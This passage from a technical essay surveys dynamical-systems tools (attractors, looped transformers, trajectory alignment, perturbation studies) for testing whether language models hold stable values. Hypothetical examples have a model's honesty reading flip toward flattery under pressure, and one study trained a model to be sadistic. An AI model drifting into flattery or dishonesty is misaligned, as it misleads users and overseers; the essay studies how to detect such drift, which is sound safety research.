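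Each network had about 500 such points, which lay along a curve. The main direction of the curve matched the direction that the network's output layer reads. Positive words such as "amazing" pushed the state toward one end, negative words pushed it toward the other, and neutral words barely moved it. When a network started from a random state it had previously visited and received no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

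In the network described in most detail, displacements along the slowest direction lasted about 1,000 tokens. The next two directions had time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest were faster. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only the slowest directions could carry information from the first sentence to the last.

The Jacobian also showed how a word enters this memory. The lasting effect of a word x on the state is approximately

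r (ℓ · J_inp x),

where J_inp says how a small change in the input changes the next state, and r and ℓ are the right and left eigenvectors for the slowest direction. The product in brackets is a single number, the part of the word's effect that will last. It was near zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. The vector r gives the direction in which the network stores that number, and it ran along the curve of fixed points.

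This account, which amounts to counting positive and negative words, explains most of what the networks do, but not all. A simple word-counting model classified 93.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.1% for the network described above. The linear approximation predicted the next state to within about 10%, but the errors accumulated over a whole review, and a fully linearised network was much less accurate than the original.

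Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push the network's state off the line attractor, and that it returns over five to ten tokens. Until then, the network responds differently to the next words, so that "not bad" counts in a review's favour. Two directions captured 96% of the variation in these departures. When the researchers removed the state's component along those directions at every step, the network still added up positive and negative words but largely stopped adjusting for context.

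Researchers usually plot the directions in which the state varies most, and these two were not among them. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found the two only by looking at where the network's response to its next input changed. A measurement of a language model's values could also miss a brief movement of this kind.

Finding the line is a success for the method, but the network's position on it records the reviewer's opinion of the restaurant, not a preference of its own. The shape of the attractor also follows from the labels the researchers chose. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), networks that sort text into N categories have attractors with N − 1 dimensions, so two categories give a line and three a triangle. Every positive or negative word moves the state along the line, so a value stored this way would persist through neutral text but change at the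 first argument against it.

### What could F be in a transformer?

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo left it to future research to extend their tools to networks that use attention. The main difficulty is that the search needs a single function that the system applies repeatedly to a state of constant size. A recurrent network has such a function, but a standard transformer does not, whether we treat layers or tokens as the steps.

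Each layer keeps the state the same size but has its own weights, so Jaca and colleagues call the map from layer to layer non-autonomous. A researcher could minimise q for layer 12 alone, holding the other tokens constant, and might well find a state that layer 12 leaves unchanged. But the model applies layer 12 only once, and layer 13 may then change that state. A fixed point for the whole stack would be a state that every layer leaves unchanged, and there is no reason to expect one.

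There are also too few layers to see a slow recovery. In a 32-layer model, a displacement that shrank by 2% per layer would still have 52% of its original size at the end. A faster recovery would be easier to see, but the feedforward objection would still apply.

Theorists can avoid the problem of a rule that changes from layer to layer by assuming that every layer is the same. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, studied attention alone, applied repeatedly with the layer number as time. The main attractor was a consensus state, in which all the token vectors point in the same direction. With a single attention head, the principal eigenvector of the "value matrix" sets that direction. This matrix transforms each token's vector before attention mixes them, and is unrelated to values in the ethical sense. At consensus, a vector's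 direction no longer depends on its token, so this attractor is a poor candidate for a value.

During generation, by contrast, the function stays the same but the state, which is the whole context, grows by one token at each step. A context of 501 tokens cannot equal one of 500, so generation has no exact fixed points.

In text generation, the closest thing to a fixed point is a repetition loop. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token and sees only the last 1,000 tokens. If all 1,000 are "the" and the most probable next token is also "the", the state maps to itself. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that repetition loops in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of older open models, behave like wells that get deeper the longer the model stays in them, up to a limit. In an ordinary dynamical system, a well's depth doesn't depend on how long the state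 has been in it. Here each repetition adds text to the context, and the longer context changes what the model does next, much as b did in the one-unit network. These loops also show that an attractor in generated text may concern only the text's form.

With a standard transformer, a researcher can still run a weaker test by adding neutral text and checking whether the value reading stops changing. This is similar to giving the sentiment networks zero input. The test could show that the reading changes slowly, but not that the whole state is at a fixed point, and there would be no single Jacobian for determining whether the state would return after a push.

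### "Concept attractors"

*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) tries to describe the layers of a standard transformer as one repeated map. In Llama 3.1 8B, questions about *The Lord of the Rings* that share almost no words have similar activations at layer 24, and questions about *Harry Potter* form a separate cluster. Based on this, Chytas and Singh propose that the layers pull each concept's prompts toward its own attractor.

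To model this, they fit one affine map per concept:

φ(V) = MV + t.

V is an activation, M is a matrix and t is a vector. The fitting procedure chooses M, t and a number of repetitions k so that applying φ k times to each prompt's activation at layer 0 gives a result as close as possible to its activation at the later layer. M must also be contractive, meaning that it shrinks every vector by at least some fixed proportion.

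That requirement guarantees a fixed point before anyone looks at the data. For any two states V and W,

|φ(V) − φ(W)| = |M(V − W)| ≤ c |V − W|, with c < 1,

so every application of φ brings all states closer together. They all approach V* = (I − M)⁻¹ t, where I is the identity matrix, and this is the only fixed point. In one dimension, the map V → 0.5V + 3 takes every starting number to 6. A contractive map fitted to a random assortment of prompts would have a fixed point too. Finding one is therefore no test of whether the model has an attractor.

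A good fit would not be much of a test either. If M is zero and t is the average of the concept's activations at the later layer, the map sends every prompt to that average in one step, and it fits well whenever the prompts cluster. The fit uses only the first and last activations, so it cannot distinguish a gradual pull from any other route to the same place. M is also too large to determine from a sample like the one Chytas and Singh use to illustrate the clusters, which has seven prompts for each of four fictional worlds. For this model, M contains about 16.8 million numbers.

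The model applies the same layers to every prompt. If those layers acted like a single contractive map, all concepts would end at the same point. Chytas and Singh get separate end points by fitting a separate map for each concept, so the end point depends on the label the researcher assigns. In a system with several real attractors, it would depend on the starting state.

For their applications, Chytas and Singh take the average activation of a concept's examples, at whichever layer best separates the concepts, and call that average the attractor. They don't use the fitted maps. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7 when the model reworded toxic sentences. But this is steering with an average activation, which would work equally well if nothing pulled activations toward the average. Chytas and Singh describe their view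 of the layers as a "meaningful (or at worst, plausible)" explanation.

A benevolence "attractor" would be no more than an average of activations from benevolent text unless it had passed tests it could have failed. Researchers could fit the map without requiring it to be contractive and check whether the eigenvalues are still below 1. They could also check whether the map predicts activations at intermediate layers for prompts left out of the fitting, and whether it does better than maps fitted to random groups of prompts.

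### Models that repeat their layers

Some newer language models do apply one function repeatedly. These looped models run the same block of layers, with the same weights, several times before producing a token, and the state stays the same size throughout. The fixed-point equation then has its ordinary meaning, where F is one pass through the block.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four looped language models settle. Each model ran for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems, and the paper measured how far the state at each earlier loop was from the final state. Three models converged quickly, but the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting.

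| Model | Parameters | Loops in training | Receives the prompt again at every loop | Converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5 billion | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 770 million | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 4 | No | No |

Even in Ouro, the steps between successive loops became very small. Small steps don't guarantee convergence. For example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. A low q at a slow point likewise shows that the state is moving slowly but doesn't show that it will stop.

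In the models that converge, each layer in the block has its own fixed point, so the state repeats the same cycle on every pass. A researcher comparing value readings should therefore take them at the same layer. Otherwise, the state's normal movement between layers could look like a change in the value.

Blayney and colleagues trace much of the difference between models to input injection, feeding the encoded prompt back in at every loop. In their tests on randomly initialised 12-layer models, no design was stable without input injection. Most were stable with it, though not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps. One of the unstable designs looked stable by cosine similarity because its state grew without limit, so each update changed the state's direction less than the one before.

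To explain the effect, they write one loop as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R,

where e is the encoded prompt, A and B are matrices and R collects everything nonlinear. If R is left out, the state converges only when the largest eigenvalue of A has a size below 1. In the trained Retrofitted Llama it was 0.48. The authors also trained small versions of Parcae in which a single number ρ replaced A. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse when the model ran for more loops than in training. With ρ = 0.25, both stayed steady.

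A few tokens never settle. Some orbit, and others keep sliding in one direction. In Huginn-0125, about 0.02% of tokens behaved like this without a system prompt. A long prompt describing the assistant as thoughtful, warm and honest about its mistakes raised the figure to 0.14%, while an equally long stretch of padding raised it only to 0.05%. Blayney and colleagues warn that the numbers depend on the settings of their detection method, but the persona prompt produced more of this behaviour across different settings. This fits the one-unit network result that an input can change the kind of attractor a system has.

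Other designers build the fixed point into the model. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, have a standard transformer propose an output vector y₀, and a second network T then refines it until

y* = T(y*, y₀).

A numerical solver looks for y* and stops when another pass would hardly change its estimate, or after a set number of steps. A model that uses this method, with 770 million parameters, outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion that had trained on twice as much text. During training, the model's first proposal also moved closer to the fixed point, until the solver could be left out with little loss in performance. Solvers, like the search for low q, can find unstable fixed points, so the Jacobian is still needed to show that nearby states flow to y*.

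#### Convergence is not yet a value

These fixed points depend on the prompt. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad feed y₀ into every step to stop the model from settling into the same state for every prompt. The formula from Blayney and colleagues, again without R, gives the fixed point (I − A)⁻¹ B e, which changes whenever e does.

As a one-number example, suppose that x is a reading for honesty and each loop applies the rule x → 0.5x + e, where e depends on the prompt. The fixed point is 2e. The eigenvalue is 0.5 for every e, so ten loops shrink any initial displacement to about a thousandth of its size. If a neutral prompt gives e = 1 and a prompt that invites flattery gives e = −1, the reading settles at 2 for the first and −2 for the second. An analysis of either prompt alone would find a very stable state, even though the honesty reading changes sign between them.

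A fixed point may also represent something other than a value. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed point as the sign that the model has finished reasoning about its input. On a mathematics problem, that would be the point where more computation no longer changes the answer. The loops also all run before the model produces the next token, so they can converge even if a value fades over the next twenty turns.

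Looped models allow tests that are impossible in a standard transformer. Huginn-0125 starts its loop from a random state, so a researcher can run one prompt from many starting states and check whether they all reach the same fixed point. If they do, that point's basin of attraction includes at least those starting states. If they reach two fixed points with opposite value readings, the random starting state determines which value the model acts on.

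The researcher could then change the prompt in small steps, from neutral to strongly hostile to the value, and track the fixed point. At each step they would record a validated value reading, the largest eigenvalue and the model's choices. If the reading changed steadily with the prompt, that would suggest the model was just following its input, as in the rule x → 0.5x + e. A reading that stayed steady and then jumped, with the largest eigenvalue approaching 1 just before the jump, would match the disappearing attractor in the tanh example. The prompt at which it jumped would show how much pressure the value could withstand.

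## Aligning trajectories before comparing them

Researchers can track a fixed point within one looped model without aligning its states, because they all have the same coordinates. The 812th number in an activation plays the same part in the computation before and after the prompt changes. Two separately trained models have no such correspondence, and neither do two recordings of the same brain made months apart. To compare trajectories in these cases, researchers first have to align them by finding a transformation that puts both in the same coordinates. A flexible transformation may also remove the difference they are looking for.

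### Different neurons, the same dynamics

A monkey that has learned to reach for a target can still do it in much the same way two years later, even though the electrodes in its motor cortex by then record largely different neurons. In *Long-term stability of cortical population dynamics underlying consistent behavior*, Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2020) asked whether anything in the neural activity stays as constant as the behaviour. They recorded about a hundred neurons at a time in six monkeys, over periods from three weeks to about two years, while each monkey moved a handle from a central point to one of several targets, usually eight.

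For each day, they found the ten directions in which motor cortex activity varied most and followed the activity along them. They call these shared signals the latent dynamics and treat each neuron's activity as its own weighted mixture of them. If the signals persist while the recorded neurons change, the paths from two days should differ only by a linear transformation. They searched for that transformation with canonical correlation analysis, which is explained below.

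In one monkey, the similarity between days averaged 0.38 before alignment and 0.93 after it. On this scale, 1 means two days were as similar as two sets of trials from the same day. Recordings from the other motor cortex implants gave similar results. Alignment also improved predictions of behaviour across days. In an example from the premotor cortex, a classifier predicted which of eight targets the monkey was about to reach for. It was right 73% of the time on the day it was trained. On another day, it was right 54% of the time using aligned activity, but only 23% of the time using the recorded neurons directly.

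Alignment did not make every pair of recordings look similar. Aligned similarity fell when Gallego and colleagues distorted the latent signals nonlinearly while preserving the main statistics of the neurons' firing, and it was also lower for simulated neurons that responded only to hand movement. But they acknowledge that their method would compensate for a linear change in the brain's own dynamics as readily as for a change in which neurons were recorded.

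They also fitted the alignment to trials sorted by target, so the fit used information about which reach was which. If the patterns for left and right reaches had swapped overnight, the alignment could have swapped them back, and the predictions would still have been accurate. This barely weakens the claim that the structure of the activity persists, but it would invalidate a study of values, because reversing a value is the same kind of linear change.

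*Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* used the same method to align recordings from different monkeys. *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons* used it to align two conditions with different meanings, performing an action on one of four objects and watching the action. A good alignment there would show that the patterns for the four objects relate to one another in similar ways in both conditions, but not that acting and watching are the same to the animal.

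### What each method ignores

Let X and Y be matrices whose columns are the states along two trajectories, in matching order. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis computes

d(X, Y) = min over C of ‖X − CY‖, with CᵀC = I,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The condition on C allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve every distance and angle within a trajectory. The method therefore ignores which way a trajectory points but not its size or shape.

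Canonical correlation analysis can also stretch and shear. It finds a weighted sum of the numbers in X and a weighted sum of the numbers in Y that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair of sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The result is a list of correlations between 0 and 1. Because the method allows stretching, a circle and a long thin ellipse match perfectly. A direction in which the states hardly vary can count as much as one in which they vary a lot, so researchers usually discard the low-variance directions first.

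Neither method uses the order of the states. Shuffling the columns of X and Y in the same way would leave both results unchanged, so neither method can show whether a trajectory was settling anywhere.

Dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, compares the rules of motion instead of the paths. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, begin by joining each state to several earlier ones, which makes it easier to describe nonlinear motion with a linear rule. If z(t) is the enlarged state, a regression then finds the matrix A for which z(t+1) ≈ A z(t). The distance between two systems is

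d(A_x, A_y) = min over C of ‖A_x − C A_y C⁻¹‖, with CᵀC = I.

C appears twice because a change of coordinates affects both the state that goes into the matrix and the state that comes out.

DSA captures how states move, including how fast they decay, but ignores where they are. For example, the rule x → 0.9x + 0.1 takes every starting state to 1, and the rule x → 0.9x − 0.1 takes every starting state to −1. Replacing x with −x turns one rule into the other, so the DSA distance between them is in principle zero. If x measured honesty, DSA would rate a system that settles at honesty as identical to one that settles at its opposite.

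### Same fixed points, different shapes

Comparing rules makes sense for recurrent networks because different networks can do the same task in differently shaped spaces. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, including Sussillo and Barak's three-channel memory task. They varied the architecture, the number of units, each unit's nonlinear function and the random starting weights.

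To compare networks on this task, they started each network many times near each of its fixed points and recorded which fixed point it moved to. The resulting maps of fixed points and transitions were very similar across architectures, whereas canonical correlation separated the networks by architecture and nonlinear function.

The fixed points did not match completely across networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. These networks were under 10% of the total, but they may have been the ones that differed most. When networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs, the structure of their line attractors still varied with the nonlinear function they used.

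On that task, canonical correlation was also higher between some untrained networks and a trained network than between two trained networks with different nonlinear functions. A high score therefore doesn't show that two networks compute the same thing, or even that both have learned the task.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks on the three-channel memory, and the DSA distances between them were all small, whatever their architecture. Their converse test is more relevant to attractors. They simulated three kinds of noisy network that make a simple decision, with two point attractors, a line attractor or a single point attractor, and gave them inputs that made all three follow the same path on average. Procrustes analysis of the average paths could not distinguish the networks, but DSA of individual noisy runs separated them almost perfectly.

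The noise made this possible because each random push is a small perturbation, and what happens next depends on the attractor. Averaging many sampled conversations with a language model before comparing them would lose this information.

### Problems with DSA

One practical difficulty is that the user has to choose how many dimensions A should have. Too many add spurious patterns, and too few lose real ones. Another is that the search for the best C is slow and can miss it. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) tested the search on pairs of matrices that differed only by an orthogonal change of coordinates, so the correct distance was zero. The best of its three new search methods found the zero more often than the original did. The paper's version of the method also chooses the number of dimensions automatically, and it ran about 15 times faster than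 the original on simulated ring attractors. A quicker method that compares only eigenvalues struggled to separate two systems that had the same eigenvalues but moved differently.

A faster search doesn't help if C is the wrong kind of transformation. Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, pointed out that DSA cannot guarantee a distance of zero for equivalent systems. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, showed that it can go wrong in both directions. Their standard of equivalence is topological conjugacy. Two systems f and g are conjugate if some one-to-one relabelling of states h satisfies

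h(f(x)) = g(h(x)),

so that taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. Such a relabelling can bend the space, which a rotation cannot do.

In one test, Godara and colleagues took a system that shrinks steadily toward a single point and relabelled its states with increasingly wavy functions. The systems remained equivalent, but the DSA distance (adjusted for the number of dimensions) rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. Godara and colleagues also describe two systems that shift endless sequences of symbols, one with two symbols and the other with three. The first has four fixed points and the second has six, so they cannot be equivalent, yet the infinite-dimensional version of a rotation converts the exact linear description of one into that of the other. Treating different systems as equivalent is the more worrying error for anyone counting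 attractors.

Their alternative considers only alignments from a list of permitted relabellings. It kept the distance below about 0.08 in the test with wavy functions, but the list included the correct relabelling, which a researcher with real data wouldn't know. Even a perfect test of conjugacy would be too permissive for values, because conjugacy allows swapping x for −x. The researcher would have to exclude that swap explicitly.

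DSA also ignores inputs. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, note that two similar systems can look different just because something drives them differently. They fit

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where u is the input, so that A describes the system's own dynamics and B the effect of the input. They simulated systems that shared A, B or neither, and scored how cleanly each method grouped those with the same A. The original approach scored 0.6 and theirs 0.94, where 1 is perfect. In a conversation, the user's messages are inputs. Without this separation, two conversations could seem to have different dynamics only because the users wrote different things.

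*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) applied this method's core estimator to recordings from animals' brains and to activations from five language models producing multi-step answers. The brain activity depended mostly on its own previous state, while the models' activations depended mostly on their input. However, this classification of the models varied with how many input dimensions the analysis included.

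Its checks on artificial systems also bear on attractor claims. In a feedforward chain whose true eigenvalues were all zero, the estimator returned an eigenvalue of about 0.5, so an analyst who treated a transformer's layers as time steps could find persistence that isn't there. Treating tokens as time steps has a different problem, because the estimated eigenvalues became unreliable when a system's state strongly influenced its own input, as happens when a model generates text.

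### When a language model needs aligning

Activations from two separately trained models need to be aligned before they are compared. It is less clear whether this is necessary for checkpoints, which are saved versions of one model from different points in training. The coordinates may stay almost unchanged over a short period of further training but not over a long one, so it is worth comparing results with and without alignment.

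Electrodes in a monkey's brain sample different neurons on different days, and alignment corrects for this change in the measurement. Two turns of one conversation with a language model need no such correction, because a researcher can record every number in the activation at both turns. The weights are also the same at both turns, and every later layer applies them to the same coordinates. If the activations rotate between turn 1 and turn 40, later layers receive a different input, and the model may act differently.

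Suppose that v is a value direction of length 1. At turn 1, the activation for an honest answer is +v and the activation for a flattering answer is −v. By turn 40 they have swapped places, much as the readings did in Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" conversations. With one column for each answer,

X = [v, −v] and Y = [−v, v].

The unaligned distance ‖X − Y‖ is √8, or about 2.8. Procrustes analysis can set C = −I, which reverses every vector, so CY = X and the distance becomes zero. Canonical correlation gives 1, the maximum. Both results are the same as if nothing had changed, even though the honest answer now has the reading that the flattering one used to have.

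Adding more items to the comparison doesn't necessarily prevent this. The reflection C = I − 2vvᵀ reverses v and doesn't change any direction at right angles to it. It would therefore perfectly fit both the swapped pair and a thousand unchanged activations at right angles to v.

#### Perfect fits from too few points

An unconstrained linear map can match trajectories that have nothing in common. In two dimensions, for example, a matrix whose columns are any two targets sends (1, 0) exactly to the first target and (0, 1) exactly to the second. An exact map also exists in 4,096 dimensions for up to 4,096 points, as long as no point is a weighted sum of the others. A 25-turn conversation with one activation per turn provides only 25 points. Canonical correlation has the same weakness, and with so few points all its correlations would generally equal 1.

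Procrustes analysis is safer, but it can still produce false matches. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, with cosines typically around 0.016. Any 25 of them therefore form almost the same shape as any other 25, and a rotation can match two unrelated sets with an error of less than 1% of their total squared length.

Gallego and colleagues avoided this problem by reducing the activity to ten dimensions and using many time points. Doing the same with a language model could discard the value direction, so the researcher should check that a value probe still predicts the model's choices from the remaining dimensions.

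### Fitting the alignment on neutral items

The way to prevent an alignment from hiding a change in values is to fit it without the value items. For two models, the procedure would be:

1. Record both models' activations on a large set of neutral items, such as factual questions that both answer in the same way.
2. Fit C on most of these items and check that it also matches the rest.
3. Without refitting C, apply it to the second model's activations on value items that played no part in the fitting.
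4. Take value readings along the first model's value direction, and compare them with both models' choices.

If the honest and flattering answers have swapped, fitting C to the neutral items should not swap them back. The table shows what a researcher would conclude about the value in each case.

| What happened | No alignment | Alignment fitted to the value items | Alignment fitted to neutral items |
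|---|---|---|---|
| Same coordinates, same value | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| New coordinates, same value | Changed (wrong) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Same coordinates, value reversed | Reversed | Unchanged (wrong) | Reversed |
| New coordinates, value reversed | Can't tell | Unchanged (wrong) | Reversed |

The last column depends on the neutral items' activations varying along the value direction v. If they don't, C = I and the reflection C = I − 2vvᵀ fit them equally well but give opposite value readings. So "neutral" has to mean that the researcher has good reason to think an item means the same thing in both models, even if its activation has a component along v. Measuring how much the neutral activations vary along v in the first model would show whether they can determine the sign of the value reading.

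When comparing two turns of one model, the unaligned reading should remain the main result. Fitting C on neutral items is a useful check, because C should be close to I. If it isn't, the conversation has changed more than just the value, and the probe may no longer work as it did at turn 1.

The fit also needs a chance level. One way to estimate it is to shuffle the pairing between items and the second model's activations, refit C, and measure the error on held-out items again. For trajectories, the shuffle must reorder only one of the two, since reordering both in the same way doesn't change the fit. Even then the test is easy to pass, because any two slow drifts resemble each other more than either resembles a scrambled sequence. Gallego and colleagues kept their distorted signals smooth, which is a fairer comparison. For language models, trajectories from unrelated conversations of the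 same length would serve the same purpose.

None of the studies of language models' values described so far used this procedure. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* concerns how models arrive at answers, not what they prefer. A good place to start would be a result from Gilg and colleagues, who trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and found that preference probes stopped transferring between the sadist and the default assistant. The training may have moved the same preference signal to new coordinates, or it may have changed how the model represents preferences. If an alignment fitted on neutral tasks restored the transfer, that would favour the first explanation. If the alignment matched held-out neutral tasks well but the probes still failed, the second would be more likely.

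## Perturbing activations and measuring recovery

A researcher can perturb an activation in one run of a model, leave a second run unperturbed, and subtract one run's activations from the other's at every later layer and token. The activations don't need to be aligned first because both runs use the same model. The researcher can perturb the model in any direction and by any amount, and can repeat the perturbation exactly, whereas the lasers in the mouse experiments could only make a few chosen neurons fire.

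The researcher chooses a layer, a token, a direction and a size for the push, then runs the same text with and without it. If h is the undisturbed activation and h′ the disturbed one, what remains of the push at layer l is

δ(l) = h′(l) − h(l).

The length |δ| measures how far apart the two runs still are. If v is a validated value direction, v · δ is the change in the value reading. The output shows whether the push changed the model's behavior. An experiment needs all three measurements because one can change while another hardly does. For example, when Gilg and colleagues deleted a preference direction from Gemma's activations, the model's choices hardly changed.

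### Moving the state between layers

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and tracked them through the later layers. They first recorded the last token's activation for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, at two points in every layer, and found the two directions in which these activations varied most. They laid a grid, typically ten points by ten, over the plane of those two directions. Then they replaced the model's activation with each grid point in turn, at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31.

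States perturbed at layer 0 often ended far from the undisturbed path, and those perturbed at layer 31 recovered even less. States perturbed at layers 7, 15 and 23 ended closer to the path and varied less. The abstract nevertheless places the attractor-like behaviour in "the lower layers", as does the discussion. "Middle layers" would fit the results better, since layer 0 is the lowest and layer 23 is nearly three-quarters of the way up. The failure at layer 31 is weak evidence either way, because almost no layers remain in which the state could return to the path.

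The comparison path came from a single sentence, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." With only one sentence, we can't tell whether a state returned to that sentence's own path or joined a route that all sentences take. The second is a serious possibility because the 1,000 passages followed a consistent path through the plane. An attractor that held a value would have to bring the state back to the right path among several.

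The replacement also erased nearly all of the activation's specific content, because a grid point specifies only two numbers and everything outside the plane takes its average value. A plot of the same two directions can't show whether that content came back. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large changes may not show how a model responds to subtler ones.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, had used a gentler disturbance. They took the last token's activation after the first layer from two prompts, A and B, and ran the rest of the model from 50 evenly spaced points between them:

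A + α(B − A), with α from 0 to 1.

One pair of prompts described a house at the end of a street and differed only in the last word, "very" or "in". As α rose from 0 to 1 in Qwen2-0.5B, the final activation hardly changed at first, then changed abruptly, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. For two prompts that ended in "mist" and "dust", the activation changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the abrupt change was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while in untrained models the activation changed almost linearly with α.

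A flat stretch means the later layers shrink a difference, so a push one-fifth of the way from A to B leaves much less than one-fifth of the final difference. A basin would behave like this, and the jump resembles its edge. But "very" and "in" are followed by different words, so the regions may correspond to next-word predictions, and a value would have to last much longer than one such prediction.

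Later research confirmed these plateaus and measured their shape. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found them in six models, including Gemma-2-9B, although Gemma had been an exception in the 2024 study. They turned an activation a toward a direction d without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) |a| d.

Here d is a unit vector perpendicular to the activation a, and α is the angle by which a is rotated toward d. The rotation was applied at layer 2, and its effect was measured at the second-to-last layer. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating toward a direction for wealth or gender changed the later activation more than rotating by the same angle toward a random direction.

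Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also turned activations toward mixtures of two directions. In their model, the effect depends on |x|^p + |y|^p, where x and y are the parts of the push along the two directions, each scaled by how sensitive the model is to it. If p is 2, an even mixture leaves the plateau at the same size as a push along either direction alone. If p is larger, an even mixture has to be larger to leave the plateau. In Gemma-2-9B, p averaged 2.42 for concept directions and 2.03 for random ones. At 2.42, an even mixture has to be only about 6% larger, but p was above 2 for concept directions in all six models. They take this as evidence that models correct errors while protecting particular features, but acknowledge that the plateaus could instead reflect broad basins of attraction, or a mechanism that returns off-manifold states to the manifold.

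Researchers build value directions from contrasting texts, much as they build these concept directions, so a value may be easier to dislodge than random pushes suggest. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, give another reason to expect this. They computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in three models and multiplied the layers' Jacobians together, which shows how a small push at the start changes the final layer's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting change was concentrated in about seven of 4,096 directions. In OLMo 3 7B, training reduced the number of directions from about 326 to 42.

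Only about √(7/4096), or 4%, of a random push's length lies along any seven given directions. Most random pushes would therefore seem to fade compared with a push aimed at the sensitive directions, even in a stack of layers with no particular state to return to.

Jaca and colleagues tracked much smaller pushes through DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A push to one token grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, the remaining push was almost exactly proportional to the original one, down to the limit of numerical precision. They found no sign of a threshold below which the model removed the push. They also estimated the largest factor by which attention and the MLP could each enlarge a small push, and it exceeded 1 for both in every layer. A second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, behaved the same way.

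Perturbations can therefore grow a lot before they shrink in the last layers. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the shrinkage reflects the model settling on its next token. If so, it is no better evidence of a stable value than the plateaus are, because two runs can agree on the next word and still behave differently 500 words later.

### Recovery without an attractor

Measurements can show a recovery when nothing has restored the state. One cause is that the residual stream gets longer from layer to layer. Suppose that a push of size 1, at right angles to the activation, survives unchanged while the activation's length R grows. The cosine distance between the disturbed and undisturbed activations is

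1 − 1/√(1 + 1/R²).

The cosine distance is 0.005 when R is 10 and 0.00005 when R is 100, so it falls by a factor of 100 although the push stays the same size. The push loses influence because each layer receives a normalised copy of the activation, but no part of the model has corrected it. Reporting |δ| alongside the cosine would distinguish this effect from correction.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) may have measured this kind of recovery in *Detecting the Disturbance*. They added concept vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the result with an undisturbed run. Over the later layers, the cosine similarity between the runs returned toward 1, and the projection of the perturbation onto its original direction decayed exponentially. They conclude that the network actively attenuates perturbations.

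Growth of the stream could explain the cosine result, and rotation could explain the projection result. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found that about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average layer Jacobians came in complex pairs, so the layers rotate pushes as well as stretching or shrinking them. A push that has rotated 90 degrees has zero projection on its original direction but may still have its full length. Another result from Hahami and colleagues suggests that some trace of the push reached the end of the prompt. When they asked the model which of ten sentences had received the push, it was right up to 88% of the time for pushes at an early layer, compared with 10% by chance.

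Normalisation can hide a push from the output completely. In many models, the last step before the output divides the activation by its length:

y = √D h / |h|,

where D is the number of dimensions. If a push doubles h, y is exactly the same as before. The output looks fully recovered, but the activation is still twice as long. Turning the activation without lengthening it, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did, avoids this problem at the moment of the push. Later layers can still change the length.

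The same effect complicated earlier research on "self-repair", in which researchers removed part of a model and other parts seemed to compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this after removing whole attention layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and estimated that normalisation alone might account for 30% of the apparent repair. Their formula for a head in the last layer gives the change in the correct next token's score as

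(S/S′ − 1) L + (S/S′) c,

where L is the original score, c is the change in the head's own contribution, and S and S′ are the numbers that normalisation divides by before and after the removal. Suppose that L is 10 and the head contributed 0.5, so c is −0.5. If removing it shortens the activation slightly, S/S′ might be 1.02. The score then changes by 0.2 − 0.51, or −0.31. Nearly 40% of the expected loss has disappeared, although no other component has changed what it does.

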